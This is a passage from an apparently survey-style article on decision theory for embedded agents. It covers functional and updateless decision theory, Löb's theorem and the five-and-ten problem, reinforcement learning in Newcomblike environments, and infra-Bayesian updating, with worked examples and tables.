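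Demski first summarized the results of Taylor and Oesterheld by saying that causal theory with SIA, evidential theory with SSA, and the first version of updateless theory are equivalent, but he withdrew this claim after Dai objected. An agent using causal theory with SIA can't coordinate even between moments with the same observation. An agent using evidential theory with SSA can coordinate between those moments, but not between moments with different observations. An agent that searches whole policies can do both.

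Demski also hoped the framework would show how an agent could learn the consequences of actions it doesn't take. An agent that repeatedly meets the transparent boxes sees the large one full only in rounds when it then leaves the small box. It therefore becomes certain that it takes one box whenever the large box is full, even if its program would nearly always take both. Demski suggested that the agent could run its own program on the observation of a full box and learn from the result. He did not manage to turn this into a working algorithm, and later stopped endorsing the research direction.

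### Existence and computational cost

An ex ante optimal strategy always exists for a single agent with finitely many choices, because its expected payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities of its actions. By the ordering above, strategies that pass each of the weaker tests also exist. Games with several forgetful players may have no Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own). In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) extended to such games the idea that an agent controls only its present action, and proved that every finite game has an equilibrium of that kind. *Imperfect-Recall Games* also shows that an equilibrium based on causal theory always exists.

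Finding the best strategy is much harder for a forgetful agent than for one that remembers. Tewolde and colleagues note that an algorithm can solve a single-agent problem with perfect recall in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. They prove that with imperfect recall, deciding whether any strategy reaches a given expected payoff is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. The problem stays NP-hard if the agent makes only one kind of observation and the tree is three steps deep, and also if there is no absentmindedness. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives a similar result for approximate answers. For any ε below 1/8, telling whether some strategy earns at least v or every strategy earns at most v − ε is NP-complete.

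The causal test is easier to satisfy. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a strategy passes the test exactly when it is a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker point of the ex ante payoff, which means roughly that no small permitted change brings a first-order gain. This result adds a converse to Taylor's condition. A program can therefore look for such a strategy by repeatedly adjusting the probabilities in the direction that raises the payoff fastest.

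Even so, the worst cases are probably hard. For a group of games that includes the absent-minded driver, finding an approximate solution is complete for CLS, a class that covers many problems of continuous local search. Computer scientists doubt that all problems in CLS have fast algorithms, but these problems can't be NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP, which most consider unlikely. The evidential and causal tests coincide in games without absentmindedness, so the same results apply to both. When a game does have absentmindedness, Tewolde and colleagues know of no full classification for the evidential test, though they show that good approximations are hard to find under standard assumptions. For either test, finding the best strategy that passes is NP-hard.

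Hardness in the worst case doesn't rule out good results on particular problems. Loch and Singh trained a memoryless agent in a simulated office with 89 states and unreliable sensors. It reached the goal within 251 steps in 77% of trials. The best earlier method they cite, which tracked a belief about the hidden state, did so in 58.6%.

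## The objection that the agent is still outside its model (2014 to 2026)

Taylor's framework can place a copy of the agent inside a predictor, but only after a modeller has specified where the copy is. The theories of 2015 require the modeller to specify even more. Researchers in agent foundations, who study ideal reasoning for agents that are part of the world they reason about, object that such theories describe the agent from outside.

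### Two copies of one program

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), which began as a 2014 technical report, considers a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal agent holds fixed the probability that the other program cooperates, so it defects, as it also does against a program of similar design.

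Soares and Fallenstein object that this reasoning includes impossible outcomes. The programs run the same code on the same input, so one can't cooperate while the other defects. Intervening on one action and leaving the other alone breaks that link. Everitt and colleagues concede that neither their causal nor their evidential agents model the environment as containing themselves, and that their causal graphs omit the logical link between an agent and an opponent with the same source code.

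The omission harms causal theory more than evidential theory. If the hidden state records what the shared code does, SCDT still defects, while SAEDT and SPEDT cooperate because an evidential agent doesn't need to know why the two actions match.

The problem also does not require an exact copy. Soares and Fallenstein mention a similar dilemma between an agent and its programmers, who can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate.

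### Why a causal agent does not repair itself

A causal agent that expects someone to copy it can foresee this problem. If it rewrites itself before the copying so that it will cooperate with its copy, both will cooperate and it will get 2 instead of 1. After the copying, it no longer wants to rewrite itself, because it regards its twin's choice about rewriting as independent of its own.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that such repairs come too late if someone already has the agent's code. In their example, retro blackmail, a researcher has the original source code of a wealthy agent. The researcher can release a computer virus that will cost each of them 150 million dollars unless the agent pays 100 million, but will do so only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent can rewrite itself so that it would never pay.

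The researcher can predict from the original code how the agent will use this chance, and won't blackmail it if the code leads to a rewrite. But the causal agent treats the researcher's prediction as independent of what it does now. If the agent is sure that the researcher expects payment, it expects a rewrite only to raise its loss from 100 million to 150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would pay 49 million to avoid the rewrite, even though the rewrite would have protected it.

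### Intervening on the output of a procedure

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes keeping the idea of an intervention but changing its target. Two working calculators that add 6,288 and 1,048 both show 7,336, even if they are on opposite sides of the universe and neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function. A coincidence, such as both calculators being pink, creates no such dependence, because the second would still be pink if the first were green.

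An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) considers what would happen if its decision procedure returned a given output. It imagines changing that output and everything that depends on it, including the choices of copies and the forecasts of good predictors, while the rest of the world stays fixed. It therefore cooperates with its twin and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. It also pets the kitten, because whether it has the parasite doesn't depend on what the procedure returns. Everitt and colleagues count these choices as winning.

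Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the procedure outputs a whole policy. This version is a form of updateless theory, and it defines the missing M, the probability of each outcome given a policy, by intervening on the procedure.

FDT also differs from both older theories in a problem that Derek Parfit devised. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take it to the city only if it promises to pay her 1,000 dollars on arrival. She can't enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy, and the agent values its life at 1,000,000 dollars. Once in the city, the FDT agent pays. Causal and evidential agents see no reason to pay, and because they know this in advance, they can't honestly promise to. If the driver misjudges honest and dishonest agents equally often, an agent that would pay loses 10,990 dollars on average, and one that wouldn't loses 990,000.

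Schwarz, a critic of the theory, traces such verdicts to the idea that a pattern of behaviour should be judged by how good it is for the agent. Causal theorists can reply, as they do in Newcomb's problem, that the best disposition and the best act may differ.

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) defend FDT against both rivals, using cases that include the traveller's choice between Damascus and Aleppo. According to *New paper* (2017), a summary of the work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a causal agent will give up any amount of utility to flee, even though it knows it can't escape. If the payoffs are the same as earlier and Death is never wrong, then under FDT staying is worth 0 and fleeing is worth −1, so the traveller stays.

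### XOR blackmail

Evidential theory and FDT both take one box in Newcomb's problem, so the problem can't show that FDT is better. Isaacs and Levinstein argue in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024) that David Lewis was right to accuse evidential theory of managing the news. But they argue that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove this, since FDT and other theories give the same verdict.

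Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which the theories disagree. They call it evidential blackmail, and Levinstein and Soares call it XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or". An agent that trades shares assigns a probability of 0.4% to a scandal that would cost it 150 million dollars. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. The researcher sends the agent a message asking for 100 million dollars if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the agent will pay after receiving the message. The message explains this rule.

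An evidential agent that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses 100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses 150 million. So it pays. But paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. An agent that would pay receives the message in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal, and one that would refuse receives it only when there is a scandal. Judged before the message, the average losses in millions are

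pay: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2

refuse: 0.004 × 150 = 0.6.

An agent that follows either of the evidential theories of 2015 pays, since the two theories agree whenever only one action remains to be taken. An FDT agent refuses to pay because the scandal doesn't depend on the output of the agent's procedure. An SCDT agent also refuses, unless the loss from the scandal comes one step after the choice.

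Soares and Fallenstein argue that Eells's appeal to self-knowledge cannot resolve the case, because a perfect predictor also foresees the result of any introspection.

However, the example needs an exceptionally good predictor. Suppose the researcher misjudges the agent with probability 0.01. An agent that refuses then gets the message because the researcher misjudged it with probability 0.996 × 0.01 = 0.00996, and because there is a scandal with probability 0.004 × 0.99 = 0.00396. If it receives the message and refuses, the probability of a scandal is only 0.28. Refusing has an expected loss of about 43 million, compared with 100 million for paying, so the evidential agent refuses. With these figures, it pays only if the error rate is below about 0.2%. If the prior probability of a scandal were one half, it would pay at any error rate below one in six.

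### What follows from an impossible output

The main objection to functional decision theory (FDT) is that nobody has explained, in general, what would follow if a procedure returned a different output. A deterministic procedure returns only one output for each input, so any other output is as impossible as 6,288 and 1,048 having a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists, and call this FDT's main drawback compared with causal decision theory.

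They consider whether the agent could instead ask what would happen if it used a different procedure. In Newcomb's problem, this changes nothing. The predictor has studied the agent's actual procedure, so the agent would have to imagine the predictor treating that procedure as if it behaved like the other one.

Their defence is that people manage this kind of reasoning. Mathematicians can discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. Most people also have some sense of how a change in their own plans would affect someone who is predicting them. This is a good reason to think useful rules of thumb exist, but it doesn't settle disputed cases. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognise its own algorithm in another programming language, or in deliberately obscure code. They also ask which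 of the programs that merely correlate with the agent's algorithm, and never refer to it, should change with it.

They try to avoid drawing these connections by hand. In their proof-based version of updateless theory, the agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a policy and a proof that returning it leads to that outcome. In retro blackmail, the researcher's forecast depends on the same code as the agent's choice, so the agent can prove that refusing leads to no loss, and it refuses.

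The method can fail even for a simple program. Suppose a program always returns "low", and the outputs "high", "medium" and "low" are worth 3, 2 and 1. A proof system can prove that the program doesn't return "medium". Since anything follows from a false assumption, it can also prove that if the program returned "medium", the outcome would be worth 3. The search may then select "medium" as the best output. The search avoids this error when it evaluates itself. If it could prove that it would not choose some policy, it would choose that policy, which contradicts the proof.

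Being able to predict others can be a handicap, even with correct proofs. In a game by Vladimir Slepnev, a person and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The person has heard that the program is a powerful predictor and writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1.

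### An agent without fixed boundaries

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) raises objections that go beyond logical links. It contrasts a person playing a video game with an agent that lives in the world it is trying to change. The player affects the game only by pressing buttons and learns about it only from the screen. An embedded agent has no such fixed channels. It is also smaller than its environment, can reason about and alter itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it.

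Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment that shows why fixed channels are a strong assumption. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to search for an oscillating circuit on real hardware. The search produced a makeshift radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. A designer who had listed the circuit's inputs beforehand would have left out radio waves.

The 2015 model fixes the actions and percepts in advance. Its percept probabilities depend on the chosen action but not on the calculation that led to it. Soares and Fallenstein worry about an agent that may overheat if it computes too much. The 2015 model can represent this only if the modeller treats thinking as an action or includes the danger in the hidden state.

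The size of the environment is a harder problem. Everitt and colleagues give their agent a probability for every hidden state and every history. An agent that is only a small part of its environment can't store a detailed model of the whole. A program can contain a description of its own code, but it can't know from that alone what the code will do. The true environment may therefore be missing from the agent's hypotheses, in which case the agent can't find it by updating with Bayes' rule. FDT doesn't remove this difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant make the same complaint about updateless theory, because it makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation.

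Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, sets aside limits of size and computation and asks whether even an ideal reasoner can see itself as both an agent and a part of nature. He requires the agent's model to include all its reasoning, including its reasoning about itself, and to exclude anything the agent is certain cannot happen. The 2015 model is incomplete by this standard because it gives probabilities for the agent's actions but leaves out the deliberation that leads to them and takes the list of options as given.

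Herrmann finds a similar gap in Jeffrey's evidential theory, which does not explain how an agent identifies its options. He proposes that an agent regards something as under its control if the probabilities it assigns to the alternatives track how desirable it finds them. For example, an agent that expects to turn left whenever turning left seems better can regard the turn as under its control.

### Taking five dollars instead of ten

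The best-known puzzle in *Embedded Agency* involves a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The agent wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and the code of its small universe, which gives it whichever bill it takes. The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10.

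Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0". Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5, so it gets 5 and the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the 10, and in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. A proof of P would therefore make P true.

The agent's proof system can carry out this argument itself. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, then supplies the missing proof:

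□(□P → P) → □P,

where □P means that P is provable. If the system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P. So the proof exists, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the 5. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the proof contains no mistake.

The agent could instead act on the first proof it finds about what taking each bill leads to. It would take the 10 here, because the sensible proof is short. But Demski and Garrabrant note that misleading proofs can also be short, and hardly get longer as the universe gets harder to predict.

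Another response is to weaken the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow statements that refer to themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid Löb's theorem. Such a change can block the proof of P, but the agent still needs a way to work out what would happen if it took the 10.

The 2015 agent avoids this problem because it never tries to derive its action from its source code. Action-positivity, the requirement that every available action have nonzero probability, lets it condition on taking the 10, and under an accurate model it would then get 10. The agent takes the 10 under all three theories. It succeeds because the modeller has already supplied the consequences of each action. Demski and Garrabrant point out that such puzzles look easy from outside because we have already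 divided the world into an agent and everything else.

A positive probability also doesn't make the agent's expectations reasonable, as the kitten problem with tiny probabilities showed. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes one path and would take the other only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. In the example of the two bills, suppose such damage has probability 0.001 and costs the agent 20 whichever bill it takes. A damaged agent takes the 10 half the time, and a sound one takes it once in 100,000 cases.

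Taking the 10 would then raise the probability of damage to 0.98. An evidential agent values the 10 at 10 − 19.6 = −9.6 and the 5 at about 4.99, so it takes the 5. Its behaviour matches the model, since a sound agent that reasons this way almost never takes the 10. An SCDT agent keeps the probability of damage at 0.001 and takes the 10, unless the cost comes one step later.

Action-positivity is only a condition on the agent's beliefs, so it produces no evidence about untried actions. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that actually takes each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. Over many similar games, it can learn that the 10 is better. But an unpredictable action may have different consequences from a habitual one. They describe an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer might accept an occasional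 random theft but would reject a candidate with a settled policy of stealing. The candidate could therefore learn from its experiments that stealing is worthwhile.

### Six theories in one kind of graph

Tom Everitt returned to the problem of logical links in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), which adds a second layer to the usual causal graph. Each ordinary variable, such as the decision, the prediction or the payoff, gets a mechanism variable that sets its probabilities. The mechanism behind the decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the decision rule to the mechanism behind the prediction, which explains why the choice and the prediction match.

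MacDermott and colleagues distinguish theories by what they condition or intervene on. An updateful theory evaluates the decision given what the agent has observed, while an updateless one evaluates the agent's decision rule and ignores the observations. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor puts the million in the second box if it expects the agent to leave the thousand behind after seeing the million.

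| Theory | Calculation | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Condition on the decision | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Causal | Intervene on the decision | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful functional | Intervene on the decision in a logical graph | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | Condition on the rule | one box | one box | cooperate |
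| Updateless causal | Intervene on the rule | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional | Intervene on the rule in a logical graph | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updateless causal theory and FDT use the same formula and differ only in the twin dilemma. Intervening on the agent's rule could mean changing what the code does on one machine, which does not affect the twin, or changing what it does wherever it runs, which changes the twin too. On the second reading, the graph has an arrow from the agent's rule to the twin's.

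This puts the logical link in the model, but the modeller must still know where to draw the arrow. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's "epistemic problem". An agent can learn correlations by watching similar agents, and it can learn ordinary causal effects from experiments that assign actions at random, as long as no predictor can foresee the assignment. But nobody can yet say, even in principle, how it could learn the effects of changing a piece of logic.

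They suggest updateless evidential theory as a probable substitute, since it needs only correlations between rules and outcomes. It seems to them to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking version of the kitten problem. XOR blackmail supports the suggestion. Conditioning on the rule before any message arrives gives the losses of 100.2 and 0.6 million calculated above, so the updateless evidential agent refuses to pay. The case therefore counts against conditioning on the act after reading the message, but not against evidential reasoning in general.

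The graphs also show a problem with predictions that the agent can see. If the agent's rule is to take one box only when the opaque box is empty, any prediction of its final choice will be wrong. Everitt and colleagues allow this rule in their version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can look inside the opaque box, even though the predictor is supposed to err only 1% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the contradiction by making predictions depend on the agent's rule, for instance on what it would do if it saw a full box. They consider only one decision, so their work doesn't show how to extend the six theories to many steps.

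### Assigning a theory to a whole population

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) makes the decision theory itself a variable in a causal model, whose equations determine each variable from its causes. The model separates the agent's beliefs from the facts. Sjölander judges a theory by the average payoff that would result if a policymaker made everyone in a population follow it.

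Sjölander proves that causal theory does at least as well as evidential theory if agents have the correct beliefs their theory needs and a theory affects payoffs only through the acts it recommends. The kitten problem meets these conditions if half the population is infected whichever theory it follows. Causal agents pet the kitten and average −4, while evidential agents refuse and average −5.

In Newcomb's problem, a theory can also affect the payoff through the prediction. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor expects people to take both boxes if everyone switches from evidential to causal theory. Evidential agents give up the extra thousand but are more likely by Δ to get the million, so causal theory does better only if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor relies on age, sex and education, which don't depend on the theory people follow, Δ is zero and taking both boxes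 does better. If it can detect how people decide from their eye movements or brain activity, Δ may be large enough for taking one box to do better.

One standard can therefore support both of the verdicts that Everitt and colleagues wanted, petting the kitten and taking one box.

If the same test were applied to two copies of a program, it would change both at once, and a theory that recommends cooperating would get 2 instead of 1. But Sjölander's framework covers only single choices between two acts, by agents that act independently of each other, so it doesn't cover the twin dilemma.

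## Environments that respond to the policy (2020 to 2026)

The 2015 model represents a predictor only as a correlation between the hidden state and the agent's actions. An environment can also depend directly on the policy, so two agents that take the same action may receive different percepts and payoffs because they follow different policies.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), give the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, when other drivers can't tell which it has chosen. The results will probably favour careful driving, because it prevents enough accidents to justify the longer journeys. But once a whole fleet drives carefully and other drivers know it, they may cut in front of the cars and refuse to give way. Journeys then take much longer, and some of the safety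 benefit disappears. The experiment only measured careful driving when other drivers didn't expect it, so its results are a poor guide to how a policy of always driving carefully would perform.

### Newcomblike decision processes

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent sees the state, and its reward and next state depend only on the present state and its action. Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process, in which both can also depend on the agent's policy π, which gives a probability for each action in each state. The transition rule is T(x, a, π) and the reward rule is R(x, a, x′, π), where x is the present state, a is the action and x′ is the next state. Unlike the hidden state s, the state x is visible to the agent.

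These rules specify an outcome even for actions that the policy never takes, so the model doesn't need to assume action-positivity. The environment responds to the probabilities in the policy, whatever action the agent then draws from them. Once the policy is fixed, the action gives no further evidence about the prediction, so conditioning on the action and intervening on it give the same value.

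In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is worth 5 and a full opaque box is worth 10. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. The predictor knows p and fills the opaque box with probability p. Taking one box is then worth 10p and taking both is worth 10p + 5, so the policy as a whole is worth

p · 10p + (1 − p) · (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

| Policy | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Value of the policy |
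|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Each half the time | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Always both boxes | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Under every policy, taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one. Yet the best policy is always to take one box.

If the predictor instead forecast each action with a fixed accuracy, an ordinary Markov decision process could describe the problem, and an agent learning from experience would find that one-boxing pays more. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI systems because these systems can at least act pseudo-randomly, and anyone with the source code may be able to work out the probabilities of their actions.

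### Why learners settle on ratifiable policies

Many reinforcement learning agents estimate the value of each action in each state, revise the estimates after every reward, and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. The true expected payoff of taking action a in state x and otherwise following policy π is q_π(x, a). Bell and colleagues call a policy π strongly ratifiable if, in each state, every action it might take maximizes q_π. The term comes from the philosophical doctrine that a decision is rational only if the acts it selects are best given that decision. Schwarz's stable acts meet a similar test.

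Bell and colleagues prove that such an agent can converge only to a strongly ratifiable policy, provided that its estimates become accurate and that it eventually takes only the actions with the highest estimates. If its policy converges, so does the environment's response, and if the agent also keeps trying every action, its estimates approach the true values under the final policy. If that policy still took an inferior action, the action's estimate would eventually fall below that of a better one and the agent would stop taking it, which contradicts the assumption that the policy was final.

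In Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes, which earns 5 when 10 is available. An agent that nearly always takes one box gets about 5 more on the rare occasions when it tries both. It therefore learns to take both more often, and the predictor fills the opaque box less often. The agent's estimates correctly compare the two actions under the current policy, but they don't show what would happen if it changed the policy.

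An agent that stops exploring can escape this. Its final policy only has to be weakly ratifiable, meaning that the actions it takes are equally good. It can therefore keep taking one box, because it never learns what taking both would pay.

The loss can be much larger in other problems. Bell and colleagues describe one with two actions, where p is the probability that the policy takes the first. The second action gives a reward of −100(p − 1/2)², and the first gives 1 more. The best policy has p = 0.505 and an expected reward of about 0.5. But because the first action is better by 1 whatever p is, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take it every time, which gives a reward of −24.

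Ratifiable policies can also be optimal. In the version of Death in Damascus with no penalty for fleeing, survival is worth 10, and Death goes to each city with the same probability that the traveller's policy assigns to that city. The only strongly ratifiable policy chooses each city half the time. This policy is also optimal, with a value of 5, whereas always choosing the same city is worth 0.

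### Learners that never settle

If small changes in the policy cause only small changes in the environment's response, a strongly ratifiable policy always exists. Bell and colleagues show that an agent may still be unable to reach it. An epsilon-greedy agent, for example, takes the action with the highest estimated value except in a small, shrinking share of trials, when it acts at random. In Death in Damascus, its policy doesn't converge because it can never give each city a probability of one half. It may spend half of its days in each city over the long run, but on any given day it picks one city with probability close to 1, and Death goes there.

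A softmax agent gives every action some probability but favours those with higher estimates, and it does so more strongly as a parameter called the temperature falls. Bell and colleagues tested this kind of agent on a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, which is also the best policy and is worth about 6.7. The temperature at round n was n^(−α). The experiment covered many values of α, with 510,000 runs for each value between 0.5 and 0.55 and 20,000 for most others. After 5,000 rounds, the agent had reliably found the best policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. The success rate had a kink at α = 0.5.

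Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions and proved that a softmax agent almost surely never converges in it, even if the agent's temperature falls slowly. The only ratifiable policy in this problem is to take each action with probability one third. Near that policy, an action becomes more rewarding the more often the agent takes it, so any small imbalance grows.

Bell and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, the same of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the agent's probabilities, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always playing rock would be worth 0, because every round is a draw. But paper then looks better by 1, so the agent moves to paper, then to scissors, and back to rock. The only ratifiable policy is to play all three with equal probability, which is worth −3. In five runs, an epsilon-greedy agent kept switching between the three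 actions, staying longer with each as time went on.

An agent could avoid these failures by learning the value of whole policies. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, it would learn that a policy that takes one box with probability p is worth 5 + 5p, and so it would take one box. They mention this approach but leave open how practical it is.

### Sets of hypotheses

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision in which the agent evaluates whole policies. It is also meant for agents whose prior lacks a grain of truth, meaning that none of their hypotheses fully describes the true environment. Vanessa Kosoy developed the theory with Alex Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, and discussed it in an interview with Filan (2021).

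Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), propose hypotheses that describe only some features of the environment. For example, a hypothesis might be that every second bit the agent receives is 0, with the other bits left open. It corresponds to the set of all probability distributions with that feature, and the agent doesn't assign probabilities to the distributions in the set. Uncertainty without probabilities is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight.

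The agent scores each policy by its lowest expected payoff under any distribution in the set, and chooses the policy with the highest score. Diffractor and Vanessa imagine an adversary named Murphy who sees the policy and then picks the worst distribution for it. If the environment isn't hostile, the agent does better than the policy's score.

### A two-branch problem

Updating is difficult with this rule, as a problem from the same post shows. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in. In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands heads, the agent gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads", and if it lands tails, the agent gets 0.5 whatever it says. Diffractor and Vanessa consider only deterministic policies, because a random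 policy assumes a source of random bits that the environment can't read.

| Answer on heads | Answer on tails | Value in COPY | Value in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The best policy is to say "tails" whichever way the coin lands. If the coin lands heads and the agent conditions each environment on this in the ordinary way, saying "heads" gives a reward of 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" gives 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 for both answers, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its policy.

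The tie becomes a reversal if saying "heads" after heads yields 0.1 in REVERSE HEADS instead of 0. The original plan still has the best worst case, 0.5, since saying "heads" on heads and "tails" on tails now guarantees only 0.3. But after conditioning on heads, the worst case is 0.1 for "heads" and 0 for "tails", so the agent says "heads" and abandons its plan.

The mistake is to forget the reward each environment would have given if the coin had landed tails. Under the plan, that reward would have been 1 in COPY and 0.5 in REVERSE HEADS, so the tails branch contributes 0.5 to the expected reward in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The agent can therefore accept a worse result on heads in COPY than in REVERSE HEADS.

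### Moving value into the offset

Infra-Bayesianism keeps these amounts by attaching a number to each distribution. The implementation paper Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, defines an affine measure as a pair (λμ, b), in which μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is its weight and b is an offset. If f gives the payoff of each history, the pair assigns it the value

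λ · E_μ[f] + b.

An infradistribution is a set of such pairs, and its value for f is the lowest value that any pair in the set assigns. After the agent observes an event L, each pair changes as follows:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λ · E_μ[(1 − L) · g]).

Here L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest, so μL keeps only the probability of the histories that fit. The function g gives the payoffs under the agent's plan. The rule increases the offset by the expected payoff from the histories that the observation has ruled out.

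In the original coin problem, both environments start with weight 1 and offset 0. After heads, each keeps half its weight. The offset becomes 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS.

| Answer after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as planned. In the version with the extra 0.1, the figure for "heads" rises only to 0.3, so the agent keeps to its plan there too.

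The last step is to rescale the figures, without changing the ranking, so that a payoff of 0 in every history has value 0 and a payoff of 1 in every history has value 1. In this example the agent subtracts 0.25 from each figure and divides by 0.5, so "heads" is worth 0 and "tails" is worth 0.5.

The rule works in general because each pair's new value is the sum of the payoffs from the observed and ruled-out branches, weighted by their original probabilities. This equals the whole policy's value under that pair before the observation. The worst case over all pairs is therefore unchanged, and so is the best way to continue. If the set contains only one pair, the offset adds the same amount to every action's value, and the agent behaves as if it had used Bayes' rule.

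The agent's best answer on heads can depend on what it would have said on tails. If it had planned to say "heads" on tails, the offsets would be 0 and 0.25, and saying "heads" on heads would give the better worst case. The agent therefore gives up separability, as a resolute agent does.

As with updateless theory, one can object that an agent that has seen heads shouldn't care what would have happened on tails. The usual defence is that guarantees for learning agents concern the total payoff as judged from the start, so an agent must stay consistent with its starting point to meet them. This gives a designer a good reason to use the rule, but it doesn't prove that an agent that has seen heads would be irrational to reject it.

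### Predictors as part of the hypotheses

Murphy sees the policy before picking an environment, so the worst case can depend on the policy even when each environment responds only to actions. Diffractor and Vanessa use this to represent predictors. For every policy the predictor might expect, they include an environment with that prediction built in. If the agent ever acts against the prediction, the environment gives it an enormous or infinite reward, which they call Nirvana. To avoid giving this reward, Murphy picks the environment whose prediction is correct.

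In Newcomb's problem, the agent expects the opaque box to be full if it takes only that box and empty if it takes both, so it takes only the opaque box.

Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* is a newer introduction that replaces the original notation. Its fifth part, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, removes the need for Nirvana. It stores the predicted policy in a hidden state and measures results as losses, so Murphy maximizes expected loss. If the agent contradicts the prediction, the probability of that history drops to zero, so the total probability may be less than 1. The missing probability adds no loss, so Murphy again has no reason to choose a false prediction.

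In this model, the agent also refuses XOR blackmail. In the example, the probability of termites is 0.01, the damage would be $1,000,000, and the blackmailer demands $1,000. An agent that would pay loses $10,990 on average, and one that would refuse loses $10,000. The agent pays in counterfactual mugging, where it makes the same decision before and after the coin toss.

For a single problem, it is fair to object that these models only return the answer that the modeller put in, because the modeller decides that false predictions don't count and the agent then acts as if predictions were true. Functional decision theory faces a similar objection because someone has to draw its logical links. The case for infra-Bayesianism is stronger when the problem repeats and the agent starts with many hypotheses. If one of these hypotheses is the model of Newcomb's problem, the agent has to learn to take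 one box to keep its regret low, where regret is the difference between what the best policy would have earned and what the agent earned.

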